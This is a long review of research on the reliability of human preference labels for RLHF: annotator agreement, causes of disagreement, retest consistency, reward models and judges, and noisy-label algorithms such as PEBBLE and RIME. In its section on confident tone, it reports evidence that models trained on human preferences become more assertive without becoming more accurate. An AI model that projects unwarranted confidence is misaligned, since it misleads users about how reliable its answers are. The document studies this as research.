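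*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that kappa for Nvidia's helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after a set of changes. These included clearer guidelines for edge cases, which could have made people agree more. They also included keeping the closest three labels and removing labellers who often disagreed with others, so the effect of the guidelines alone is unknown. A last filter raised kappa to 0.791. By the end, Nvidia and its contractor had thrown out about half of all the labels.

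HelpSteer3-Preference attributes its agreement score of 0.890 to the combination of strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. Its comparison with the previous dataset seems slightly off. It lists a score of 0.878 for 9,125 pairs, but that count appears to include pairs whose ratings average zero, and the earlier paper reports 0.843 when those pairs are included.

Filtering may still be sensible for training, but the raw scores of 0.27 to 0.49 are a much more informative measure of how often people agree than 0.89.

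### Experts and crowd workers

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tested whether it matters who does the labelling. In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two screened experts judged every pair of answers. Even the two experts gave different labels half the time. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowd workers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other, the two groups preferred opposite answers 9.2% of the time. A similar comparison on MT-Bench, a smaller set of human judgements, gave 8.5%.

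Jha treats the 9.2% as a minimum, because pairs on which both groups are unanimous are probably the easier ones. However, chance could produce about the same number. Leaving ties aside, suppose that on every pair 82% of experts prefer one answer and 82% of crowd workers prefer that same answer. When two experts agree with each other and two crowd workers agree with each other, the experts and crowd workers will choose different answers about 9% of the time. Comparing two crowd workers with two other crowd workers would show how much of the difference comes from expertise.

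Across all 10,461 pairs, the share with opposite winners depends heavily on what the analyst does when the two members of a group disagree. It is 2.5% if every split counts as a tie, and 29.8% if splits are decided in favour of answer A.

### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the causes of disagreement. They used the individual labels from about 10,000 MultiPref pairs and 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, including the pairs that Nvidia had removed for high disagreement. They counted a pair as diverging if labellers preferred different answers and at least one labeller had more than a slight preference. For HelpSteer2, they treated a one-point difference between ratings as a slight preference and any larger difference as a clear one.

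By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one labeller who clearly preferred it. MultiPref's higher rate of divergence is partly due to its having more labellers per pair, which makes it more likely that at least two disagree. For example, if 80% of people prefer answer A, three labellers will split 48% of the time and four will split 59% of the time.

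The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
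| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer used 356 words and the other 53, so people could understandably disagree about which is better. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. The request was vague, and both answers were reasonable readings of it. One was an introduction from a reliable, scalable server, and the other showed a command prompt.

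The last category in the table covers errors by the language model, such as invented facts, which some labellers miss or consider less serious than others do. Missing a false claim is a labelling mistake, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, because more than 75% involve factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified request.

That conclusion is plausible but stronger than the method supports. The researchers assigned the causes themselves, and their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of about 0.59. More importantly, a difference in length doesn't show that length caused the labellers to disagree. Answers from two models nearly always differ in length, even when the disagreement comes from a labeller clicking the wrong one. Estimating how often length matters would require knowing how often lengths differ in pairs on which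 everybody agrees.

### What reward models and judges do with contested pairs

If people are evenly split between two answers, a good reward model should give both answers similar scores. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models based on Llama 3 8B, some with majority votes and others with every individual label. They tested whether a small gap between two scores indicated clear disagreement among people.

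The models gave contested pairs score gaps at least as large as those they gave agreed pairs. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair gets a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair, and guessing gives 0.5. The models trained on majority votes scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, and training on all the labels did not help. Two much larger public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref. A language model trained against such scores would learn to satisfy one group of users as strongly as if everyone had agreed.

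The researchers' alternative predicts an average reward and a spread for each answer, with a wide spread for an answer that some people love and others hate. It raised the AUROC for detecting contested pairs to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and was just as accurate at predicting preferences. A second version, which predicts how many people will give each rating from 1 to 5, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2 with slightly lower accuracy. Both are improvements, but even an AUROC of 0.65 means ranking a contested pair above an uncontested one only 65% of the time, so the detector will miss many contested pairs.

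Model judges behave in much the same way. On MultiPref, a judge using a standard prompt picked a winner for 73% of the pairs on which people agreed and 74% of the pairs on which they disagreed. It picked a winner for only 43% of the pairs that people mostly called ties, so its verdicts reflected whether two answers were similar but not whether people disagreed about them.

Where people disagreed about whether the model should have refused a request, the model judge preferred the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also examined WildBench, a public benchmark scored by a model judge, and looked at the 50 prompts that their method rated most divisive. Of these, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge favoured the complying answer every time. Six others included an answer that asked the user to clarify, and that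 answer lost in five of them. A developer who deliberately builds a model that is cautious or asks questions will therefore lose points on prompts where people are divided.

### Does the disagreement come from the item, the labeller or the task?

Some pairs may be hard enough to divide any group of people, however the question is asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this with 720 of Anthropic's pairs, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Their 33 students did two versions of the task at different times, with the items reshuffled. In one version, they rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers, chose one or neither, and said how much better their choice was. Two students judged each item, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

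The two students agreed about as often when they rated answers separately as when they chose between them directly. Their labels matched 54% of the time when the ratings were converted into preferences (kappa 0.38) and 59% of the time for direct choices (kappa 0.40). Developers often assume that comparing two answers is easier than rating one, but this study found no sign of it.

The two formats produced different labels. A student's ratings implied the same preference as that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, barely more often than two different students agreed when choosing directly. Students also disagreed about mostly different items in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students were at least three points apart, and the overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was only 0.25, where 1 means identical sets. They conclude that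 very few items are ambiguous for everybody and that disagreement depends mostly on the design of the task.

The experiment can't establish this because it didn't repeat the same format with the same students, so some of the change may come from people answering inconsistently. With only two labels per item, a large gap is also partly due to chance. About 10% of items were ambiguous in one format and 13% in the other, and two unrelated sets of those sizes would overlap by about 0.11. The observed overlap of 0.25 suggests that ambiguity depends somewhat on the item.

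To vary the labellers more drastically, the researchers used language models of up to 8 billion parameters and inferred each model's preference from how well it predicted each answer. The models' labels agreed with one another much more than the students' did, usually with a kappa above 0.8. The models also disagreed on different items from the students, with an overlap below 0.07. These were small models used in an unusual way, so the results may not hold for current language models used as judges.

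### Can a model measure human error?

Several groups have used models to estimate how many human labels are wrong. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, assembled a committee of eight highly ranked reward models. Each scored both answers in every HH-RLHF pair, and the researchers counted how many preferred the answer that the human had chosen:

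| Reward models that agree with the human | Helpful pairs | Harmless pairs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

The first two rows add up to just over 25% of the dataset, and the paper describes this portion as unreliable. Yeh and colleagues also asked three people to judge 40 pairs from each of the four groups and explain their choices. The labellers had the extra options "both are good" and "both are bad".

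Some of the original labels were plainly wrong. When one user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the original labeller preferred the answer that suggested asking the dog. In some pairs, all eight reward models scored the rejected answer higher. Where new labellers overturned the original label on these pairs, the researchers attributed 64% of the cases to clear mistakes. These pairs make up only 7% of the dataset, so even if the new labellers had overturned every one of their labels, clear mistakes among them would amount to less than 5% of the data. This estimate is based on at most 40 pairs.

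When the three new labellers disagreed with one another, the researchers attributed only 2% of cases to clear mistakes and 94% to subjective questions, different criteria or different thresholds for what counts as good enough. Many of the harmlessness pairs contained two bad answers, such as two sets of tips for cheating in an exam. The original labellers and the reward models still had to pick one.

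Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, report much higher estimates of noise, at 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a dataset drawn from online forums. They report under 4% for HelpSteer, an earlier Nvidia dataset. They used Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels contradicted by a classifier. The usual procedure is to train the classifier on part of the data, use it to predict the remaining labels, and flag items where it assigns an unusually high probability to a different label.

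A flag can mean that either the human or the classifier made a mistake. A classifier that could barely tell preferred answers from rejected ones would flag close to half the items, which is about the share flagged in SHP.

The data format may be another problem. Pan and colleagues' method scores one answer at a time, and their count of 321,600 HH-RLHF items is exactly twice the number of pairs in its training set, so they seem to have labelled each preferred answer "good" and each rejected one "bad". If so, when a labeller correctly picked the less dangerous of two dangerous answers, that answer was labelled "good", and an accurate classifier would flag it. HelpSteer's labellers rated answers individually, so its labels do not have this problem.

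Yeh and colleagues trained a model on the uncleaned dataset with DPO, and it matched 72% of the test set labels. This is also direct evidence against reading the 39% as a rate of random mistakes, because if 39% of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect model would match only 61%.

### Why a model's disagreement is weak evidence

The members of a committee of eight reward models may share mistakes, because reward models often learn from the same datasets, some of which contain labels written by GPT-4. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared three model judges with people on questions that had no objectively correct answer. The judges agreed with people about 70% of the time and with one another about 80%.

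The models could have agreed with each other more often than people did because they were more accurate or because they shared biases. If every question had a right answer and all errors were independent, the two agreement rates would imply that the models were right 89% of the time and people 76%. But the questions were chosen because they lacked a right answer, and the model judges shared at least one bias, which raises agreement without improving accuracy. All three chose the second answer too often, although the order was random and people chose it half the time.

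Comparisons with experts are also inconclusive. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), ordinary labellers agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time, and AI labellers did so about 64% of the time. Models have improved a lot since then. Jha's three more recent model judges agreed with MultiPref's crowd workers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with its experts, so a model can look more or less reliable depending on which people it is compared with.

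*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many human ratings for each answer and found that model scores tracked human ratings less closely when people disagreed about an answer or considered the alternatives similarly good. When a model disagrees with a human label, it is therefore better to show the pair to more people than to count the label as an error.

### Error to remove or difference to keep?

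Pan and colleagues take the first view. They attribute conflicting labels to tiredness, inattention, lack of expertise or subjective bias, and worry that a reward model will memorise these labels. Nvidia's researchers acknowledge that people can differ for legitimate reasons, but they still discard strongly contested pairs because they cannot tell with confidence which answer is better.

Some researchers who work with language data have long held the opposing view, that labellers can disagree without any of them being mistaken. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) summarises work showing that labels for sexism, toxicity and similar qualities vary systematically with the labeller's gender or race. A majority vote can then discard one group's judgement without correcting any mistake. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument about everyday requests.

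Both views are right about some pairs. Some opinions, such as that one should ask the dog, don't need to be preserved. But evidence from Zhang and Yeh suggests that much of the disagreement in these datasets concerns style, unclear requests or how to weigh helpfulness against caution, although neither study measures the proportion well. Filtering by agreement removes both kinds of disagreement, which leaves the reward model with fewer examples from which to learn that people are divided.

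Keeping the disagreement in the labels has limits, because a language model that gives everyone the same answer must still choose a length and a tone. Contested labels are useful mainly if the developer acts on them, such as by training the model to ask what the user wants or to adapt to different users. Developers can also separate differences in taste from disagreements about facts when they collect the labels. MultiPref's labellers judged truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness separately as well as giving an overall preference. Two people who agree that both answers are true but prefer different ones probably differ in taste. If they disagree about truthfulness, somebody needs to check the facts.

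Most research on disagreement assumes that labellers differ in stable ways, because of their background or beliefs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that one person also judges the same answers differently under different working conditions. With only one label from each person, this can't be distinguished from a difference between people, and the only way to find out is to ask the same person again.

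## Does the same person give the same answer twice?

An experimenter can show a labeller the same pair of answers again a few days later and see whether the judgement changes. This test–retest consistency measures stability but not validity, which is whether the judgement measures what the experimenter wants to know. If one labeller takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each could be perfectly consistent over time even though they are judging different things.

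A reward model can learn a weak preference from inconsistent answers. Someone who would choose response A three times out of four weakly prefers A, but would contradict themselves on 37.5% of retests, since two choices match with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625.

### A three-day retest

Few studies have people answer the same question twice. An exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which tested whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about them. Participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to such facts and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

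| First judgement | Preferred the same answer again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Someone with an 80% chance of choosing their favoured answer each time would give the same answer on 68% of retests. But the 24 mismatches may not all be reversals, because the scale included "about the same", and a move from "slightly better" to a tie counts as a mismatch.

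There are too few judgements here to show that strong preferences are more stable, though it makes sense that they would be. The difference of 15 points has a margin of error of about 22. The true margin is probably wider, because this calculation treats ten people's judgements as 75 independent ones. The pairs should also have been easier to judge than usual, because a language model had chosen those with the most substantial differences.

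The researchers trained and tested their reward model only on "much better" judgements, and it correctly predicted 72.8% of the test judgements. That is close to the 73.9% retest rate, but the model may still have room to improve. If every mismatch in the retest was a reversed preference, the highest accuracy a model could reach would be somewhere between 74% and 85%, by the same calculation as for two different labellers.

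### Inconsistent scores in two datasets

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing datasets for cases where one person had scored nearly the same thing twice. The first, PRISM, contains 8,011 conversations between people around the world and 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Participants scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as 1 to 100 without showing them the number.

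The second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains requests to a chatbot but not its answers. 100 people scored the same 150 requests for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately chose mostly borderline requests, so people's scores are probably less stable here than on ordinary ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a labeller's scores.

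| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by one person | 683 | 673 |
| Scores at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median person's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Both overall rates include differences that are not contradictions. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical answers. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the researchers thought one request was more harmful than the other. In 106 of the 240 cases, people scored the more harmful request clearly higher, as they should have. Without those cases, the PluriHarms rate falls to about 20%.

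The median for PRISM, 56.4%, could in principle be this far above the overall rate of 19.9%, because people with more pairs have more weight in the overall rate but not in the median. Suppose one person has 90 pairs, nine of them inconsistent, and two others each have five pairs, three of them inconsistent. The overall rate is then 15%, but the median person's rate is 60%.

That probably didn't happen here. An appendix analyses a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent, and the median fits that pool. The appendix also cites an earlier draft's figure that 26.55% of PRISM labellers had at least one inconsistency. If that figure refers to the 683 pairs, most of those labellers had no inconsistencies, so the median person's rate was zero.

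The larger pool, with 43,933 pairs, may not measure inconsistency at all. Kirk and colleagues count 42,306 pairs in which one person scored two models' answers to the same opening message. The two counts are so close that the pool may consist mostly of such pairs, which people were supposed to score differently.

### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 PRISM cases in which one person had given the same model's identical answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. They sorted the cases into four types:

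| Type | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no view but must answer | 25 (57%) | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | The person misreads the task or the answer | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 |
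| Genuine but unsettled preference | The person has a real view that is not yet firm | 1 (2%) | A reply that agrees with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from political surveys. In 1964, Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest discarding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking better questions where people construct their preferences, and fixing the task where it confuses people. They would still train on genuine preferences, even unsettled ones.

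These percentages describe only cases that the researchers selected for their large gaps. The 25 non-attitudes are less than 4% of the 683 similar pairs. Kirk and colleagues report 44 cases, apparently not selected for large gaps, in which one person scored identical answers to the same prompt. The scores differed by an average of only 5.8 points.

Many of the repeats may not be retests over time, either. After the opening message, PRISM participants saw two answers from the same model at once, and a model sometimes writes the same answer twice. In one case, two copies of a reply to a thank-you message in the middle of a conversation about investing got scores of 100 and 50, and they were very probably shown side by side. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, which could also mean that the participant never moved the slider.

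The sorting is partly circular because the researchers used the type of content to help choose each case's category. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, ended up as non-attitudes, which the researchers consider evidence that their categories are meaningful.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to preference labels, because both datasets contain scores rather than choices. A rater might score two answers 80 and 60 one day, then 60 and 40 the next. The 15-point rule counts both answers as inconsistently scored, even though the rater prefers the same one each time.

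### Does wording change the judgement?

PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used its seven pairs of similar requests to test whether wording changes people's judgement when the substance stays the same. In three of the pairs, they considered the two requests equally harmful. On these, 70.8% of responses differed by at most 15 points, 12.5% by 16 to 30 points and 16.7% by more than 30.

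| Subject of the two requests | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | People more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app, more than a fifth of people changed their score by over 30 points, but their changes cancelled out, so the average barely moved. For the reactor, the first wording scored 15 points higher on average, and one person gave one wording 100 and the other 0. Asking more people would not remove the average difference.

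The reactor requests may not be quite equivalent, though. One is about ignoring alarms and the other is about maximising power output, which sounds more like something a reckless engineer would ask for than a saboteur. A single researcher decided which requests were equally harmful, and with only three pairs, one debatable decision matters a lot.

On the other four pairs, 7.9% of responses clearly put the two requests in the wrong order. One person gave 100 to a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. The researchers also call 65.1% of the responses on these pairs "marginally inconsistent". By the appendix's definition, this means only that the person scored the two requests within 15 points of each other. The main text defines the category differently, but under that definition there would be more inconsistent pairs than the 240 the researchers counted.

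They also surveyed 15 people with two pairs of reworded requests. Two people (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more.

### What happens without the inconsistent labellers?

According to the paper's abstract, filtering out the most inconsistent labellers flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms requests and shifts average scores by over 13 points. Both figures seem to overstate the effect.

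To find inconsistent labellers, the researchers grouped the requests into themes such as privacy and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of their scores drawn at random}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the person's scores vary as much within a theme as across random requests. The researchers split the labellers at the median ratio, and the more consistent half gave scores 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, half that difference.

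For the harm labels, the simulation repeatedly drew five people for each request and took a majority vote, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. Excluding the less consistent half of the labellers changed the label for 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3%, compared with drawing from everyone, while excluding the more consistent half changed 11. The published figure of 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Drawing from a random half would probably also change some of these labels, because so many of the requests are borderline, but the simulation did not test this.

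A bigger problem is that the ratio does not measure whether people give the same request the same score twice. A theme contains both mild and serious requests, so a careful labeller should score them differently. Someone who gives every request in the theme 100 has a ratio of zero and a very high average. This could explain part of the correlation of −0.65 between people's inconsistency and the severity of their scores.

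Ghafouri and colleagues did not retrain a reward model, and they say it is still unknown whether filtering or reweighting labellers this way would improve one.

### Inattention, noise models and cost

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that people who answered inconsistently weren't paying attention. They reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that these inconsistencies depend on wording and content. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits hardly predict who is inconsistent, so a developer could not easily screen such people out in advance. Still, a moment of boredom could also lead someone to give the same greeting three different scores, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot observe what people were thinking.

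Another objection is that richer noise models can already handle unstable labels, for example by giving each labeller their own error rate within the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers answer that a guess should be thrown away, whereas a judgement that depends on wording is still partly informative. This is convincing when each person answers only once, because no model can distinguish a guess from a weak preference using one answer. They also argue that the errors lean towards leniency and so do not cancel out, but this argument depends on the inconsistency ratio and is much weaker.

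Cost is less of an obstacle, since the researchers estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add 250 dollars to a labelling budget of 5,000 dollars. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, with at least 20 other items in between. That would be enough to identify someone who always guesses but not to rank careful labellers, because a consistency of 70% over 20 repeats has a margin of error of 20 percentage points.

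### Ratings against choices

The form of the question can also change the answer. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had 13 people rate single answers from 1 to 7 and 13 other people choose between two answers or call them equal. They combined three people's judgements in each format, converted the ratings into preferences and compared the results on 500 pairs:

| Result | Share of pairs |
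|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% |
| One gives a tie, the other a preference | 45.0% |
| The formats favour opposite answers | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues describe about 60% of comparisons as inconsistent. Three-quarters of these are ties in only one format, and true reversals make up just 14% of all pairs.

Since different people used each format, some of the inconsistency is disagreement between people. If a tie against a preference counts as half an agreement, the two formats agree 63.1% of the time. Under the same scoring, one person's choices agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, so changing the format made no more difference than changing the person. This comparison may hide a small effect of format, because three people's combined judgements should be more reliable than one person's.

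Dsouza and Kovatchev's students did each format only once, so the study can't separate the effect of format from the ordinary variation in a person's answers. That would require the same people to do each format twice.

Bansal and colleagues also found that the format can affect which system seems better. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to select the best of 64 answers from a small language model. People then judged the selected answers against those of a stronger model. When people chose between answers, the ratings-trained reward model raised the win rate by 5.3 points and the choice-trained one by 11.2. When they rated the answers separately, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points, so the choice-trained model no longer had an advantage.

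In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), new labellers scored PRISM answers as text or as audio. Readers gave almost the same average score as the original participants, but listeners gave scores about 7 points higher. This difference matters if a developer combines scores from both formats. It would not affect preferences between two spoken answers if listening raised both scores equally.

### The pull of a confident tone

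A retest cannot detect a bias that people apply every time. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found one such bias, towards confident-sounding answers.

In a first test, crowd workers rated a set of answers that included some written for a different prompt. They scored these lower than the proper answers more than 97% of the time, so nearly everyone was paying attention. But they also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although their instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the prompt. A bad overall impression of an answer had apparently affected their judgement of its factual accuracy.

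In a second experiment, the researchers told language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of workers scored the quality of the answers, another marked errors and a third scored assertiveness. The researchers also checked a sample for errors themselves. Workers missed some factual errors, and missed more when the answer was assertive. They thought cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

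Quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may also sound more confident, so this doesn't prove that tone raised the scores. The evidence on factual errors is stronger, though the researchers who designed the experiment also supplied the reference judgements.

If people reward confidence, a model that learns from their labels may become more confident without becoming more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this in Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data. It sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality, but they compared only a few models, which also differed in many other ways.

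PRISM gives a rough idea of how much other features of style matter. Kirk and colleagues found that a refusal lowered an answer's score by 9 points, a list raised it by 7, and every 100 extra characters raised it by almost 3. Together, the features they measured, which did not include assertiveness, explained less than 6% of the variation in scores.

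## How are human labelling errors simulated, and which algorithms withstand them?

To measure how much labelling errors hurt a learning algorithm, an experimenter needs to change the error rate while keeping everything else the same. This is easy with simulated labellers but nearly impossible with people. Simulated labellers also save human time, and the known reward used to generate their labels can also be used to score the trained policy. For these reasons Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, consider simulated labels a core part of evaluation, but they warn that such labels leave out tiredness, distraction and disagreement between people.

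### Six simulated labellers

Christiano and colleagues' simulated labeller always picked the segment with the higher total reward. For B-Pref, Lee and colleagues wrote a more fallible one, which handles each pair in four steps:

1. If both segments earned less than a minimum total reward, it skips the pair.
2. If the two totals are closer than a set threshold, it records a tie.
3. Otherwise, it picks a segment at random, with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry model.
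4. It flips that choice with probability ε.

The probability in the third step is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(A) - G(B))}}, \qquad G(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^A$$

where H is the number of time steps in a segment and $r_t^A$ is the reward that segment A earns at step t. The constant β sets how rational the labeller is. At zero it flips a coin, and as β grows it picks the higher-scoring segment more and more reliably. A discount γ below 1 gives less weight to the early steps, like a person who mostly remembers how the clip ended.

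Lee and colleagues used this program to make six labellers. One is perfect, and the other five each change one setting. Suppose a walking robot stumbles through two segments of five steps. In segment A it earns 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0 points, and in segment B it earns 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the totals are 4 and 3. The thresholds for skips and ties are each a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over five steps, so if that average is 50, each threshold is 5.

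| Labeller | Setting changed | Label for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | A |
| Stoc | β = 1 | A with 73% probability, otherwise B |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | A with 90% probability, otherwise B |
| Skip | Skips poor pairs | No label |
| Equal | Records close totals as ties | Tie |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | B, because the discounted totals are 2.7 and 2.9 |

If every reward in the two segments is ten times larger and the threshold stays at 5, Skip and Equal choose A, and Stoc errs only about once in 22,000 pairs. Mistake still errs once in ten. Stoc therefore errs mostly on close pairs, while Mistake errs just as often on obvious pairs as on close ones. The same β also produces different error rates on different tasks, because their rewards have different scales.

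### PEBBLE against PrefPPO

Lee and colleagues used these labellers to compare two algorithms. PrefPPO is Christiano and colleagues' method with PPO as the reinforcement learning step. PPO learns from the policy's latest behaviour and then discards it. PEBBLE, which three of the four B-Pref researchers had developed, uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores old behaviour and learns from it repeatedly. The stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recalculates them all after each update.

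PEBBLE also begins with a practice period without labels, in which the agent earns reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. This makes the first segments a labeller sees varied enough to be worth comparing. Lee and colleagues gave PrefPPO the same practice period and the same way of choosing pairs, so the two algorithms differ mainly in how they train the policy.

They trained both algorithms on two walking tasks (Walker and Quadruped) and two robot-arm tasks (Button Press and Sweep Into), with ten runs per condition, and compared interquartile means. PEBBLE scored higher in most cases, with the largest margins on the robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, the labellers that give wrong labels at random. The interquartile mean may understate this problem because it ignores the worst quarter of the runs, so an algorithm can fail completely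 in two runs out of ten without lowering its score.

More surprisingly, on Quadruped the labellers that skipped pairs (Skip) or recorded ties (Equal) were more useful than the perfect one (Oracle). A likely reason is that Oracle gives the same label whether a segment is slightly or much better, while a tie pulls the two segments' scores together. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) later found the same pattern with PEBBLE. It scored 620 on Quadruped with Oracle, 743 with Equal and 776 with Skip, though these are averages of five runs that varied a lot.

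Lee and colleagues also tried Christiano and colleagues' method of assuming that labellers answer at random 10% of the time, but it barely helped PEBBLE on Walker with the Mistake labeller. The allowance was too small because half of random answers are correct by chance, so it covers only 5% wrong labels, while the Mistake labeller produces 10%.

### Filtering out suspicious labels

Runs by Cheng and colleagues suggest that the harm from 10% wrong labels depends on the task, although later papers often cite B-Pref as showing that this error rate can badly damage performance. With 10% of labels flipped, PEBBLE's score on Walker fell from 877 to 749 out of 1,000, and its success rate on Button Press fell from 100% to 93%. With 30% flipped, the score was 431 and the success rate was 22%.

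Cheng and colleagues built RIME on top of PEBBLE to withstand such errors. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so that early in training a wrong label tends to have a large loss. Suppose the reward model gives the correct label at least a 90% chance on every pair. The loss on a correct label is then at most 0.105, and the loss on a flipped one is at least 2.3. RIME uses this gap to sort the labels:

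- It trains on labels whose loss is below a threshold, which it sets loosely at first and tightens as training goes on.
- It ignores labels with a higher loss.
- It reverses labels to which the reward model gives less than a one-in-a-thousand chance.

A filter of this kind can reject correct labels if the reward model starts out inaccurate. RIME therefore trains the reward model during the practice period to predict the reward for exploring, which gives it a better start than random scores would.

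| Task | PEBBLE, no flips | PEBBLE, 30% flipped | RIME, no flips | RIME, 30% flipped | RIME, 30% flipped, no extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (score) | 877 | 431 | 959 | 741 | 493 |
| Quadruped (score) | 620 | 125 | 678 | 301 | 117 |
| Button Press (success) | 100% | 22% | 100% | 80% | 39% |
| Hammer (success) | 37% | 9% | 56% | 59% | 2% |

The last column matters because Cheng and colleagues gave the algorithms more labels when a larger share of them were wrong. At a flip rate of 30%, they provided twice as many labels as at 10%, and four times as many for Hammer. Without the extra labels, RIME did about as well on the two walking tasks as PEBBLE did with twice as many, although wrong labels are still harmful.

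A simpler filter, which drops up to 30% of the pairs, choosing those with the largest losses, came close on two tasks. With 30% of labels flipped, it scored 295 on Quadruped and succeeded 74% of the time on Button Press. However, its cap happened to match the true flip rate, which nobody would know in practice.

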